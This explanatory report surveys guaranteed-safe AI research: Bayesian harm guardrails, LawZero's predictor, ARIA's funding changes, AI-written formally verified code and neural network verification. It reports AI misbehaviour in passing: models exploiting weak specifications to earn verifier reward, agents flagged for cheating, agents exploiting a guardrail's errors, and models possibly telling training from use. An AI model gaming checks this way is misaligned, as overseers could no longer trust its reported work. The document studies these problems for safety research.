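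The set of theories is also assumed to be countable. If a theory includes a number that can take any value in a range, such as the exact rate of a reaction, a smooth prior gives each single value a weight of zero. The cutoff in the second bound would then have to be below zero, which makes the bound uninformative. Rounding the rate to a grid makes the set countable again, but the true value probably lies between two grid points. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* treats these two assumptions as the frontier of the research rather than embarrassing limitations.

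Even when the true theory is in the set, the data may not distinguish it from the others. For example, the theories "this variable is 1 when harm occurs" and "this variable is 1 when the sensor records harm" agree on all the data as long as the sensor works. But according to the second theory, an AI system that expected to disable the sensor would cause no harm. A low cutoff helps here because it keeps both theories in the cautious set. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt at tampering.

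### Approximating the posterior with a neural network

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for theories rich enough to describe the world. Bengio prefers to train a neural network to approximate it, and he helped develop one method for this, the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet. A GFlowNet builds a theory step by step, for instance by adding one causal link at a time. Training adjusts the probability of each choice until the network generates each finished theory with probability proportional to its score. If the score is the theory's prior weight times the probability it gives to the data, the network samples from the posterior.

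The name comes from an analogy with water in branching pipes. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 90, 9 and 1. If 100 units enter, the first junction sends 99 toward A and B and 1 toward C. The next junction splits the 99 into 90 and 9. The network learns these splits locally, without listing every theory and adding up the scores. Once trained, it can produce a new sample in a few quick steps.

Researchers have inferred causal structures and sampled from language models in this way, which Bengio and colleagues cite as a sign that the approach is feasible. But the proportions are right only if training succeeds completely. If training never explores the branch that leads to C, the network may send no water there, and both the average and the worst case will miss the 0.9. The harm bounds do not cover this, which is again the problem of missing modes, because they apply to the exact posterior.

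Sampling is also a poor way to find the theories that caution depends on. A theory with a weight of 1% turns up about once in a hundred samples, but finding one with a weight of one in a hundred million takes about a hundred million samples. The paper concedes that finding the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

An AI agent that proposes actions may also learn to exploit the estimator's errors, much as a search for cheap grid policies would exploit errors in the grid model. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the estimator's errors.

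### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio addresses the last problem with an estimator that can check agents that have goals but has none itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve co-authors, proposes a *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts the world without acting in it. In the long term, it would have an explicit Bayesian world model and a separate inference engine. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

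A probability "given X" is undefined if X has a probability of zero, and unreliable if X is nearly impossible. The proposal is to reject questions with such premises when harm could result. This is cautious, but the guardrail then cannot assess some unprecedented actions, which may be the ones that most need assessing.

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. ARIA and the Future of Life Institute have also supported the work, so it shares some funders with the other camps.

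Outside critics question whether the guardrail is useful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system, and that if the filter is equally capable, there is little reason to use the untrusted system.

### How the 2026 predictor is supposed to work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is LawZero's most detailed account of the design. It describes a predictor that answers questions of the form "how probable is y, given x?" and would approximate the posterior over a very large set of statements in ordinary language.

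The first step is to rewrite the training data. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record becomes "this website stated that the Earth is flat". Only measurements, computations and proofs count as facts. The predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. A user who asks whether the Earth is flat should then get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of what people write.

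Training pushes the predictor toward the posterior on a fixed dataset and must not reward it for the effects of its answers. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and customers who read the forecast withdraw their money. If training rewarded forecasts that came true, the predictor could learn to make forecasts that cause bank failures. Under LawZero's rule, the outcome cannot influence the current training run, though it may enter the dataset for a later predictor.

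LawZero calls this property *consequence invariance*, which formally requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a reshuffling of equally probable futures. One of the paper's examples shows that this protection has gaps. In it, a number moves up or down at random, and the predictor's forecasts influence it. An invariant predictor cannot steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behavior would steer it toward −5. But it can steer the number toward 0, because the mirror image of that behavior also steers it toward 0.

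When someone asks a question, separate code compares the odds of harm if the system releases its prediction with the odds if it withholds it. The system withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by a set amount or more. For example, going from a one-in-1,000 chance of harm to two in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

Small increases in the probability of harm can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and these increases add together, a one-in-1,000 chance of harm becomes about 13%. The safety argument must therefore also assume that the combined effect of the answers stays within a limit, even when the predictor is perfect. LawZero leaves this assumption to be established for each deployment.

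### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above the overall limit.

The proof sorts predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when networks are initialized at random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is at most C × R, and so is the overall probability of a dangerous predictor. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, this bound would be one in a million.

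The proof is correct and very short. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly. LawZero argues that C is small because training rewards only accuracy, which gives no advantage to dangerous predictors over others that are equally accurate.

The paper argues for a small R on the grounds that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, serious harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

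The paper offers this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks' errors are often far from independent. A predictor with one misconception, say that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and the share could then be close to 1%. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the estimate can fail badly if harmful errors follow directions that training constrains only loosely. Searching a band for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small, if it turned up many, but could not establish it.

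In its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters because LawZero is already researching agentic extensions.

The paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for rewriting the data rather than a finished algorithm. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model. LawZero has published an experiment on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activations at one sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. Since one of the disturbances resembles a technique used in training, a model might be able to tell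 training from use. The experiment provides evidence about the risk that Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but it did not test Scientist AI itself.

### How close this comes to a sound bound

The 2024 result for general data is closer to a sound bound than the word "asymptotic" suggests, because it holds at every finite time and for every action, with a known probability of failure. Using it requires computing the posterior exactly and knowing a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

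The Bayesian approach also requires more of its set of theories than the world-model camp requires of a sound over-approximation. The stormwater tank's model covers every pattern of rain within its inflow limit, but a Bayesian set must include a theory that gives the exact probabilities of the real pattern. But the Bayesian approach can use experience to discard theories, whereas the tank's model stays equally vague until an engineer changes it.

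The 2026 predictor is less cautious. Its guardrail uses the posterior's overall probability of harm, which for the reactor is the average of 0.0117, rather than the worst case among plausible theories. LawZero also defines safety relative to the posterior, so a predictor that reports 0.0117 is still honest by this definition even if C is true and the real probability of harm is 0.9. The paper states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards.

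Other members of the coalition would therefore want more, judging by their general standards. LawZero leaves bounds on the predictor's error at a finite time to future work, so the predictor does not yet meet the standard for a strong guarantee in the 2024 paper that Bengio co-wrote. ARIA would also expect an adversarial search for the worst case, and Omohundro's gatekeeper would reject the reactor's new temperature because an estimate of 0.0117 is not a proof.

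A proven error limit would meet the first of these demands, but it would show only that the predictor's answers are close to the posterior. The plant would need separate evidence that the posterior is right about the reactor.

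## AI-written software with machine-checked proofs

The bounded-target camp avoids most of the difficulty of modeling the world by targeting software, which is already a mathematical object. A person writes down what a program must do. An AI writes the program and a proof that the program does it, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof.

This approach is close to the hardware camp's proof-carrying code, and Max Tegmark promotes both. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), a short conference talk, Tegmark proposed that developers deploy only verified software extracted from their most powerful neural networks, never the networks themselves. He said that if Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and would then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

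Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that it can export grows with its intelligence. He supports this with an analogy to cats, which cannot write code, and people, who can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He calls the method *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the AI writes.

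### One function, from specification to proof

Suppose a person wants a function that returns the largest number in a list. The list has n entries, a[0] to a[n − 1], and at least one entry. The specification puts two conditions on the result m:

1. For every position i, a[i] ≤ m.
2. For some position i, a[i] = m.

The AI writes code that sets m to a[0], then goes through the positions k = 1, 2, …, n − 1 in order. Whenever a[k] is greater than m, the code sets m to a[k].

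The proof needs to show that each time the code is about to check a[k], m equals one of the entries before position k and is at least as large as all of them. This statement holds at the start, when k is 1 and m is a[0]. If a[k] is greater than m, the code sets m to a[k], which is larger than all the earlier entries. If not, m stays the same and is already at least a[k]. Either way, the statement holds for the next position. After the last step, k is n, so the statement covers the whole list, which proves both conditions.

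How much of the proof the AI has to write depends on the language. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the AI mainly has to supply the intermediate statement, and an automatic solver completes the proof. Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust, also uses a solver, but its proofs often have to rule out overflow because they cover the limited-size whole numbers that real machines store. In Lean, the AI has to construct the argument itself, with help from commands that fill in routine steps.

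### Specifications that wrong code can pass

If the person forgets to require that the result be in the list, a function that ignores the list and always returns the largest number the machine can store will pass. If the person forgets to require that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, a function that returns a[0] will pass. The checker is right to accept both programs, since each meets its specification.

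*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is easier to overlook. The specification requires the result to satisfy a condition named "MaxCorrect", but MaxCorrect only requires that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0, even for the list [5, 3, 7], therefore comes with a valid proof. A reviewer who reads only the condition's name will miss the problem.

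Careful reviewers miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It requires every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", but an empty list always meets both requirements, because the specification doesn't require the result to include the shared elements.

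*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a June 2026 letter by Nora Ammann in SoTA Letters, reports that a team at the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The theorem is valuable because it rules out corrupted files. But a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem alone does not prove that the program compresses anything.

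### The 2025 vericoding results

In his talk, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The researchers assembled 12,504 specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software, and used language models to translate many of them between the three languages. After automatic quality checks, 10,868 remained.

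In each test, a model received a specification with gaps where the code and proof should go. A script searched the model's answer for known tricks, such as a command that tells the verifier to assume what it is supposed to prove. The verifier then checked the completed file. If it reported errors, the model saw them and tried again, with up to five attempts per task, or ten on a set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. The nine models had no special training for this work.

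| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,300 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus (Rust) | 2,166 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Tegmark's figures are those in the last column. A user could achieve them by running all nine models and keeping any answer that passes, but no single model did nearly as well.

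He also said that the success rate on an easier task, proving existing code correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The first figure is for one model from June 2024, and the second is the combined result of several models in 2025. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, which is still a large improvement.

Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. On the 62 large-number tasks, which resemble the arithmetic in cryptography, the combined success rates were only 48% in Dafny, 5% in Verus and 13% in Lean. The table's Lean total excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which allow more trivial solutions.

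Bursuc and colleagues then inspected a random sample of successful answers by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had badly translated specifications, so in nearly a quarter of the sample the model had solved a different problem from the intended one.

### From single functions to whole projects

The 2025 scores are out of date, and later benchmarks use harder problems. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses classical algorithms, including advanced data structures and graph algorithms. In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex solved about 43% of these tasks in Dafny and 12% each in Verus and Lean, with eight rounds of repair. These scores are lower than those from 2025 because the tasks are harder.

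By August, researchers were testing agents on entire software projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) turned 43 real projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 specifications in total. The projects covered areas such as blockchain protocols, distributed systems and security-critical parsing. An agent had 90 minutes to write all the code for a project and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs.

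GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, and the ones it failed to prove were hard. Ye and colleagues found that successful agents build a library of intermediate results and reuse it in many proofs. The unproved specifications tended to form clusters that depended on a few facts the agent never discovered, such as a property that has to hold throughout a project, however often its functions run. The graders rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications as cheating.

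In five cases, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. The specifications allowed this because they covered only what the code computes, and the new code still gave correct results. A company that cares about speed would have to include speed requirements in the specification.

Even with these limits, completing 27 projects is far beyond what any model did in 2025, when the best one solved 18% of much smaller Lean tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) summarizes the progress in AI mathematics that partly explains this improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard a year later and has also solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul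 Erdős. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems.

A proof either passes the checker or fails, so developers can generate millions of attempts and train a model on the ones that pass, without anyone grading them. Proofs about software can be checked automatically in the same way, but models have much less verified software than formal mathematics to learn from.

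### The messaging app

Tegmark also announced in November 2025 that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying the messaging app Signal. He said it would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app".

Tan, whose thesis Tegmark supervised, documents work on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal uses. He describes the library as formally verified, and he turned the verification project into a benchmark in which an AI has to supply missing Lean proofs. His own system did poorly on the benchmark in preliminary tests, although it had raised the success rate on a small set of vericoding tasks from 46% to 69% by splitting each proof into smaller goals and repairing failed attempts.

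A verified library is only a small part of a verified app. Its proof can show that the arithmetic behind the encryption is right, but not that the app stores its keys safely or sends a message to the contact the user chose. Each of these properties needs its own specification, and some depend on the phone's operating system.

### Translating intentions into specifications

Christian Szegedy's 2020 proposal relied on machines to translate mathematics into a formal language, a task called *autoformalization*. In 2025 he joined Math, Inc., which builds autoformalization systems. That year its system Gauss, guided by human experts, produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes are below a given number.

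Mathematics suits this approach because experts usually agree on what a published theorem means. Even so, translating one into a formal language can be slow. Tan reports that in one well-known project, a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

Requests for software are rarely as precise as theorems. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps a single copy of the 2, while another might want [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears more than once. An AI can formalize either version correctly, but only the user can say which one they meant.

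Lahiri describes two measures that can help users judge a specification using only a few examples of inputs with correct outputs. A specification is *sound* on the examples if it accepts all the correct outputs. Its *completeness* is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects.

The faulty specification for common elements can be tested on the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. It accepts the correct output, [2, 3], so it is sound on this example. If a program then tries four wrong outputs, [2, 3, 5], [3, 3], [2] and the empty list, the specification rejects [2, 3, 5] because 5 is not in both lists, and [3, 3] because it repeats an element. It accepts [2] and the empty list, so its completeness is only 50%, and a reviewer can see from those two outputs that it doesn't require every common element to be included. In the full evaluation that Lahiri reports, automatic measures of this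 kind found five errors that human reviewers had overlooked.

Another system, TiCoder, looks for inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and prompts the user to pick the right one. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written programs the developers judged correctly from 40% to 84%. These methods still depend on someone trying the right example, so a specification that fails only in a rare situation will look complete until that situation comes up.

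### Cheaper proofs put more weight on the specification

When proofs took years, the specialists writing them had time to notice that a specification was wrong. An AI that finds a proof in minutes may never flag the error, and may even benefit from it.

Tan observed this in training. He rewarded models whenever Dafny accepted their programs, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. But the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. This required no intention to deceive, because any accepted program earned the reward. After he removed the vulnerable tasks, a better training method raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

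A high verification rate can therefore mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7 and tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks. The verifier, Dafny, accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those had no conditions on their results, so it had mostly checked basic matters such as whether they always finish. The method's prompt had not asked for such conditions, so leaving them out was not a model error.

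In the researchers' system, every program came with a proof that it met a separate specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The specifications most likely left something out, although errors in the tests or tools could explain some of the failures.

No program can confirm that a specification captures what people want, which weakens the case for relying on the checker alone in GS AI. If the AI that writes the software also writes the specification, people have to find any flaws in the specification themselves.

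ARIA accepts this in its May 2026 thesis and expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them. It wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples. It also grants that the benefit people get from AI in this work depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and it leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. This position is more cautious than Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that their design would hold against any adversary.

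### How ARIA changed direction

ARIA's original plan included giving £18 million to a single nonprofit for machine-learning research to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper workflow needed. ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

ARIA canceled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In the agency's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. The chief technology officer asked why they did not stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway.

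ARIA moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools, which had been for controlling physical systems such as power grids. It expanded their purpose to include verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents.

ARIA then also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It did so because AI progress had refuted the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Anyone can run an openly available model without a gatekeeper, so a safe deployment method would protect people only from AI whose developers chose to use it. Existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

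Around this time Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch, took over from Dalrymple as director. Her May 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the overall change: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

If general-purpose models can already do the work, ARIA can keep its original goal and save the cost of building special ones. Without an international agreement, however, the goal has to change. The 2024 plan was for developers to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. ARIA now assumes that many will not, and its 2026 plan is to protect the systems that such AI might attack.

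The first proposed use is in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections, and became exposed to attack when they moved to the internet. Ammann's letter adds that finding and patching individual bugs helps attackers about as much as defenders, who also need time to install each patch. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The usual obstacle is the amount of work required. The verified operating-system kernel seL4, for example, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

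ARIA offered £20 million for this work, with a first deadline of July 1, 2026. Teams build a component in eight-week cycles, and in each cycle an independent "red team" attacks the result, which can reveal failures that the specification didn't cover. By October, ARIA was funding eight projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its announcement describes the potential benefits but reports no results.

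The call remains open. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists funding for three to six more teams at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave October 31 as the next deadline for proposals.

### A retreat or a first step?

Someone who supported the program in 2024 could reasonably call this a retreat. ARIA had promised to show an AI controller running a physical system under a quantitative guarantee, and to use that demonstration to change how the world deploys advanced AI. It has since canceled the competition to build the AI and the main funding round for the demonstration. A verified firewall blocks forbidden traffic whether a person or an AI sends it, but it doesn't guarantee what an AI will do with the access it is allowed. Of the eight projects, the work on containing AI agents seems closest to the original aim, though its proofs would cover the container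 rather than the agent inside it.

The May 2026 thesis presents cybersecurity as a starting point. As the tools mature, ARIA wants to move on to distributed software, to code verified together with a model of the hardware it runs on, and then to cyber-physical systems, where software interacts with physical processes in areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. Some of the resulting products would be planning tools whose recommendations carry guarantees, and others would be automated systems with a simplex design, certified as a whole.

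Research on the theory also continues, although several projects have closed. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on the formal certification of AI agents and on supermartingale certificates, the kind of proof that gave the drone its 95% guarantee. The aim is still to build sound over-approximations of many kinds of system.

The thesis distinguishes between *scale*, meaning how large and close to real use a verified system is, and *scope*, meaning what kinds of system people can model. Cybersecurity work will mostly improve scale. It should produce better proof search, certificate storage and tools for reviewing specifications, all of which a grid project could use. But verifying firewalls will not show whether a model of the grid has left something out, because a firewall's environment consists of packets, which have an exact format, while a grid's includes weather, aging equipment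 and customers.

On balance, the change means that ARIA itself will probably demonstrate less. The program ends in late 2027, which leaves little time to put a certified controller in a real grid, and according to the thesis, the most consequential applications should come from others afterward. They could still use the tools as a first step. ARIA's own intentions will be clearer in 2027, when it has to decide whether to open another funding call for applications beyond cybersecurity.

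## Verifying an AI system or verifying what it produces

ARIA's cybersecurity proofs are mostly about software that an AI writes, attacks or runs inside. A proof could also be about the AI's own *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network responds to every input. So far such proofs work only for fairly small networks and simple properties, and leading GS AI proponents do not plan to use them on large models, even though they would seem the most direct way to guarantee that an AI is safe.

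### Four things a proof can be about

Suppose a water company wants AI to control the drain of the stormwater tank. It could ask for any of four proofs:

- A proof about *weights* might cover a small network that reads the water level and sets the drain. It would show that the network opens the drain at every reading from 50 to 100 cubic meters.
- A proof about a *policy in operation* would combine that network with the model of the tank. It would show that the tank never overflows if at most 8 cubic meters flow in each hour. Certificates for neural controllers are of this kind.
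- A proof about a *single plan* would cover one schedule of drain openings that an AI proposes for tonight.
- A proof about an *artifact* would cover a short control program that an AI writes once and that then runs without the AI.

| Object | What the verifier checks | How often | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network's response to every input in a stated set | Once per version of the network | What the response does to the tank, and how the network handles other inputs |
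| Policy in operation | Every course of events that the world model allows under the policy | Before deployment, and again when the certificate expires or the model changes | That the world model is right |
| Single plan | The results of that plan in the world model | For every plan | That the world model is right, and that the next plan will pass |
| Artifact | Whether the program meets its specification | Once per version of the program | That the specification is adequate, and that the machine runs the program as written |

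The first two proofs get harder as the network grows, because the verifier has to analyze the network's calculations. When the proof is about a plan or an artifact, the AI can be any size, because the verifier examines only the AI's output. However, each new plan needs its own proof, which must be finished in time for the plan to be used. An artifact such as a program needs only one proof, but the finished program cannot draw on the AI's abilities when something unexpected happens.

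### Interval bounds on two neurons

Most weight-level verifiers work by *bound propagation*. They start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the method's main weakness with two neurons. The following version adds ReLU, the step in which a neuron replaces a negative result with zero.

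The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The neurons calculate h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is z = h₁ + h₂. Suppose the property to prove is that z never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method treats each range separately. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum of z is 2. The two neurons cannot both reach 2 at once, because h₁ does so only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. The interval method does not account for both neurons using the same x₂.

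A better method keeps a formula in terms of the inputs. For any y between −2 and 2, max(0, y) is at most y/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. That is still too weak to prove the property, so the verifier can split the problem into cases. If x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5. If x₂ is between 0 and 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ at most 1. Both cases give at most 2.5, and negative values of x₂ give the same bound by symmetry, so the property holds for every input.

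As with control certificates, the number of cases grows quickly. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and splitting the range of each in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases. Real verifiers split more selectively, often on whether a particular neuron outputs zero. But the general verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Bounds also get looser as a network gets deeper. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, the verifier fell back on plain intervals for some intermediate steps, which loosened the bounds by about 4 to 6 for a four-layer network and by 750 or more for a six-layer one.

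### How large a network current tools can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools that attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers had created in two months with an AI coding tool, settled only 56 fewer.

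The networks and properties vary widely:

| Network | Parameters | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice stays within limits for a range of encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each color value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
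| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

The winner scored 2,344 points on 24 sets of problems worth at most 100 each, so it must have settled some of the VGG16 problems. But there were only 18 VGG16 problems, and the easiest kind changes a single pixel. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet their designers had to limit them to two or three layers and replace a standard component to make verification manageable. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

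Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Researchers trained one image classifier so that verifiers could prove its labels stay the same when each color value changes by up to 2/255. It labeled 83.5% of images correctly, and a verifier could prove the correct label stable for 66.0%. For a version trained for changes of up to 8/255, the same two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

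These proofs require more to be taken on trust than Lean proofs, which small checkers confirm. A positive answer is usually only as reliable as the verifier's code, and Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool. They eventually want to require each positive answer to come with a proof that can be checked separately.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues wrote in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) that verification of large language models still relied mainly on probing and testing. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) targets models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current chatbots. Specifying what to verify is also difficult. The requirement that a label stay stable is easy to write as a formula over inputs and outputs, but nobody has a comparable formula for the requirement that an answer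 be honest.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Bound propagation uses the network's weights but no understanding of what the network has learned. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the algorithm that a trained network uses, and a verifier could use such an explanation to identify cases it can skip. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

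They trained 151 such models, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. A transformer's attention step sets how much each part of the input counts. In these models, a number counted about 3.4 times as much as one that was smaller by 1, and the model then copied the number that counted most.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A shorter proof uses the structure of attention, which mixes the contributions of the four numbers. To cover the input 10, 63, 25, 40, it is enough to check simplified versions such as 10, 63, 10, 40 and 25, 63, 25, 40, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. If the model is right on all the simplified versions, it is also right on the original. Still shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation:

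| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Each of the model's matrices has a small unexplained remainder. When the matrices multiply, these remainders mostly don't reinforce one another, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so a short proof has to allow for the case where they do. In some of the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. They suggest that researchers might accept arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, though this would mean giving up the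 proof.

This is a serious obstacle for larger networks, where errors pass through many more layers. The theorem also concerns an average over all inputs and requires a definition of the right answer, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the method, and describes it as useful mainly for grading explanations, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound. The method can serve that purpose even if it never works on networks as large as those behind chatbots.

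### Turning a network into a program

Researchers can also use interpretability to replace the network. Michaud and colleagues automated this for very small recurrent networks, which read their input piece by piece and carry a memory forward. Gross and colleagues describe the method as borrowing from mechanistic interpretability to produce programs from these networks.

For example, a recurrent network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit has to remember whether to carry a 1. If its memory always stays close to one of two values, the network can be converted into a program that stores the carry as 0 or 1 and follows a short list of rules. Researchers can then verify the program like any other software. The program doesn't have to match the network exactly, because nobody will deploy the network.

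Tegmark's plan to deploy only verified code extracted from powerful networks needs this step to work at a much larger scale. A language model could instead write the program directly from a specification, which avoids this step and is simpler when someone can supply the specification. Extraction would matter more for skills that a network has learned but that neither people nor the network can write as code.

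### What proponents propose to verify

Hatfield-Dodds argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "model weights are just completely intractable to reason about." Ammann largely agrees. She writes in a footnote to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that GS AI seeks guarantees about the formal world model, not about large AI models. The world model might contain small neural networks, but none close to the size of the models that worry safety researchers.

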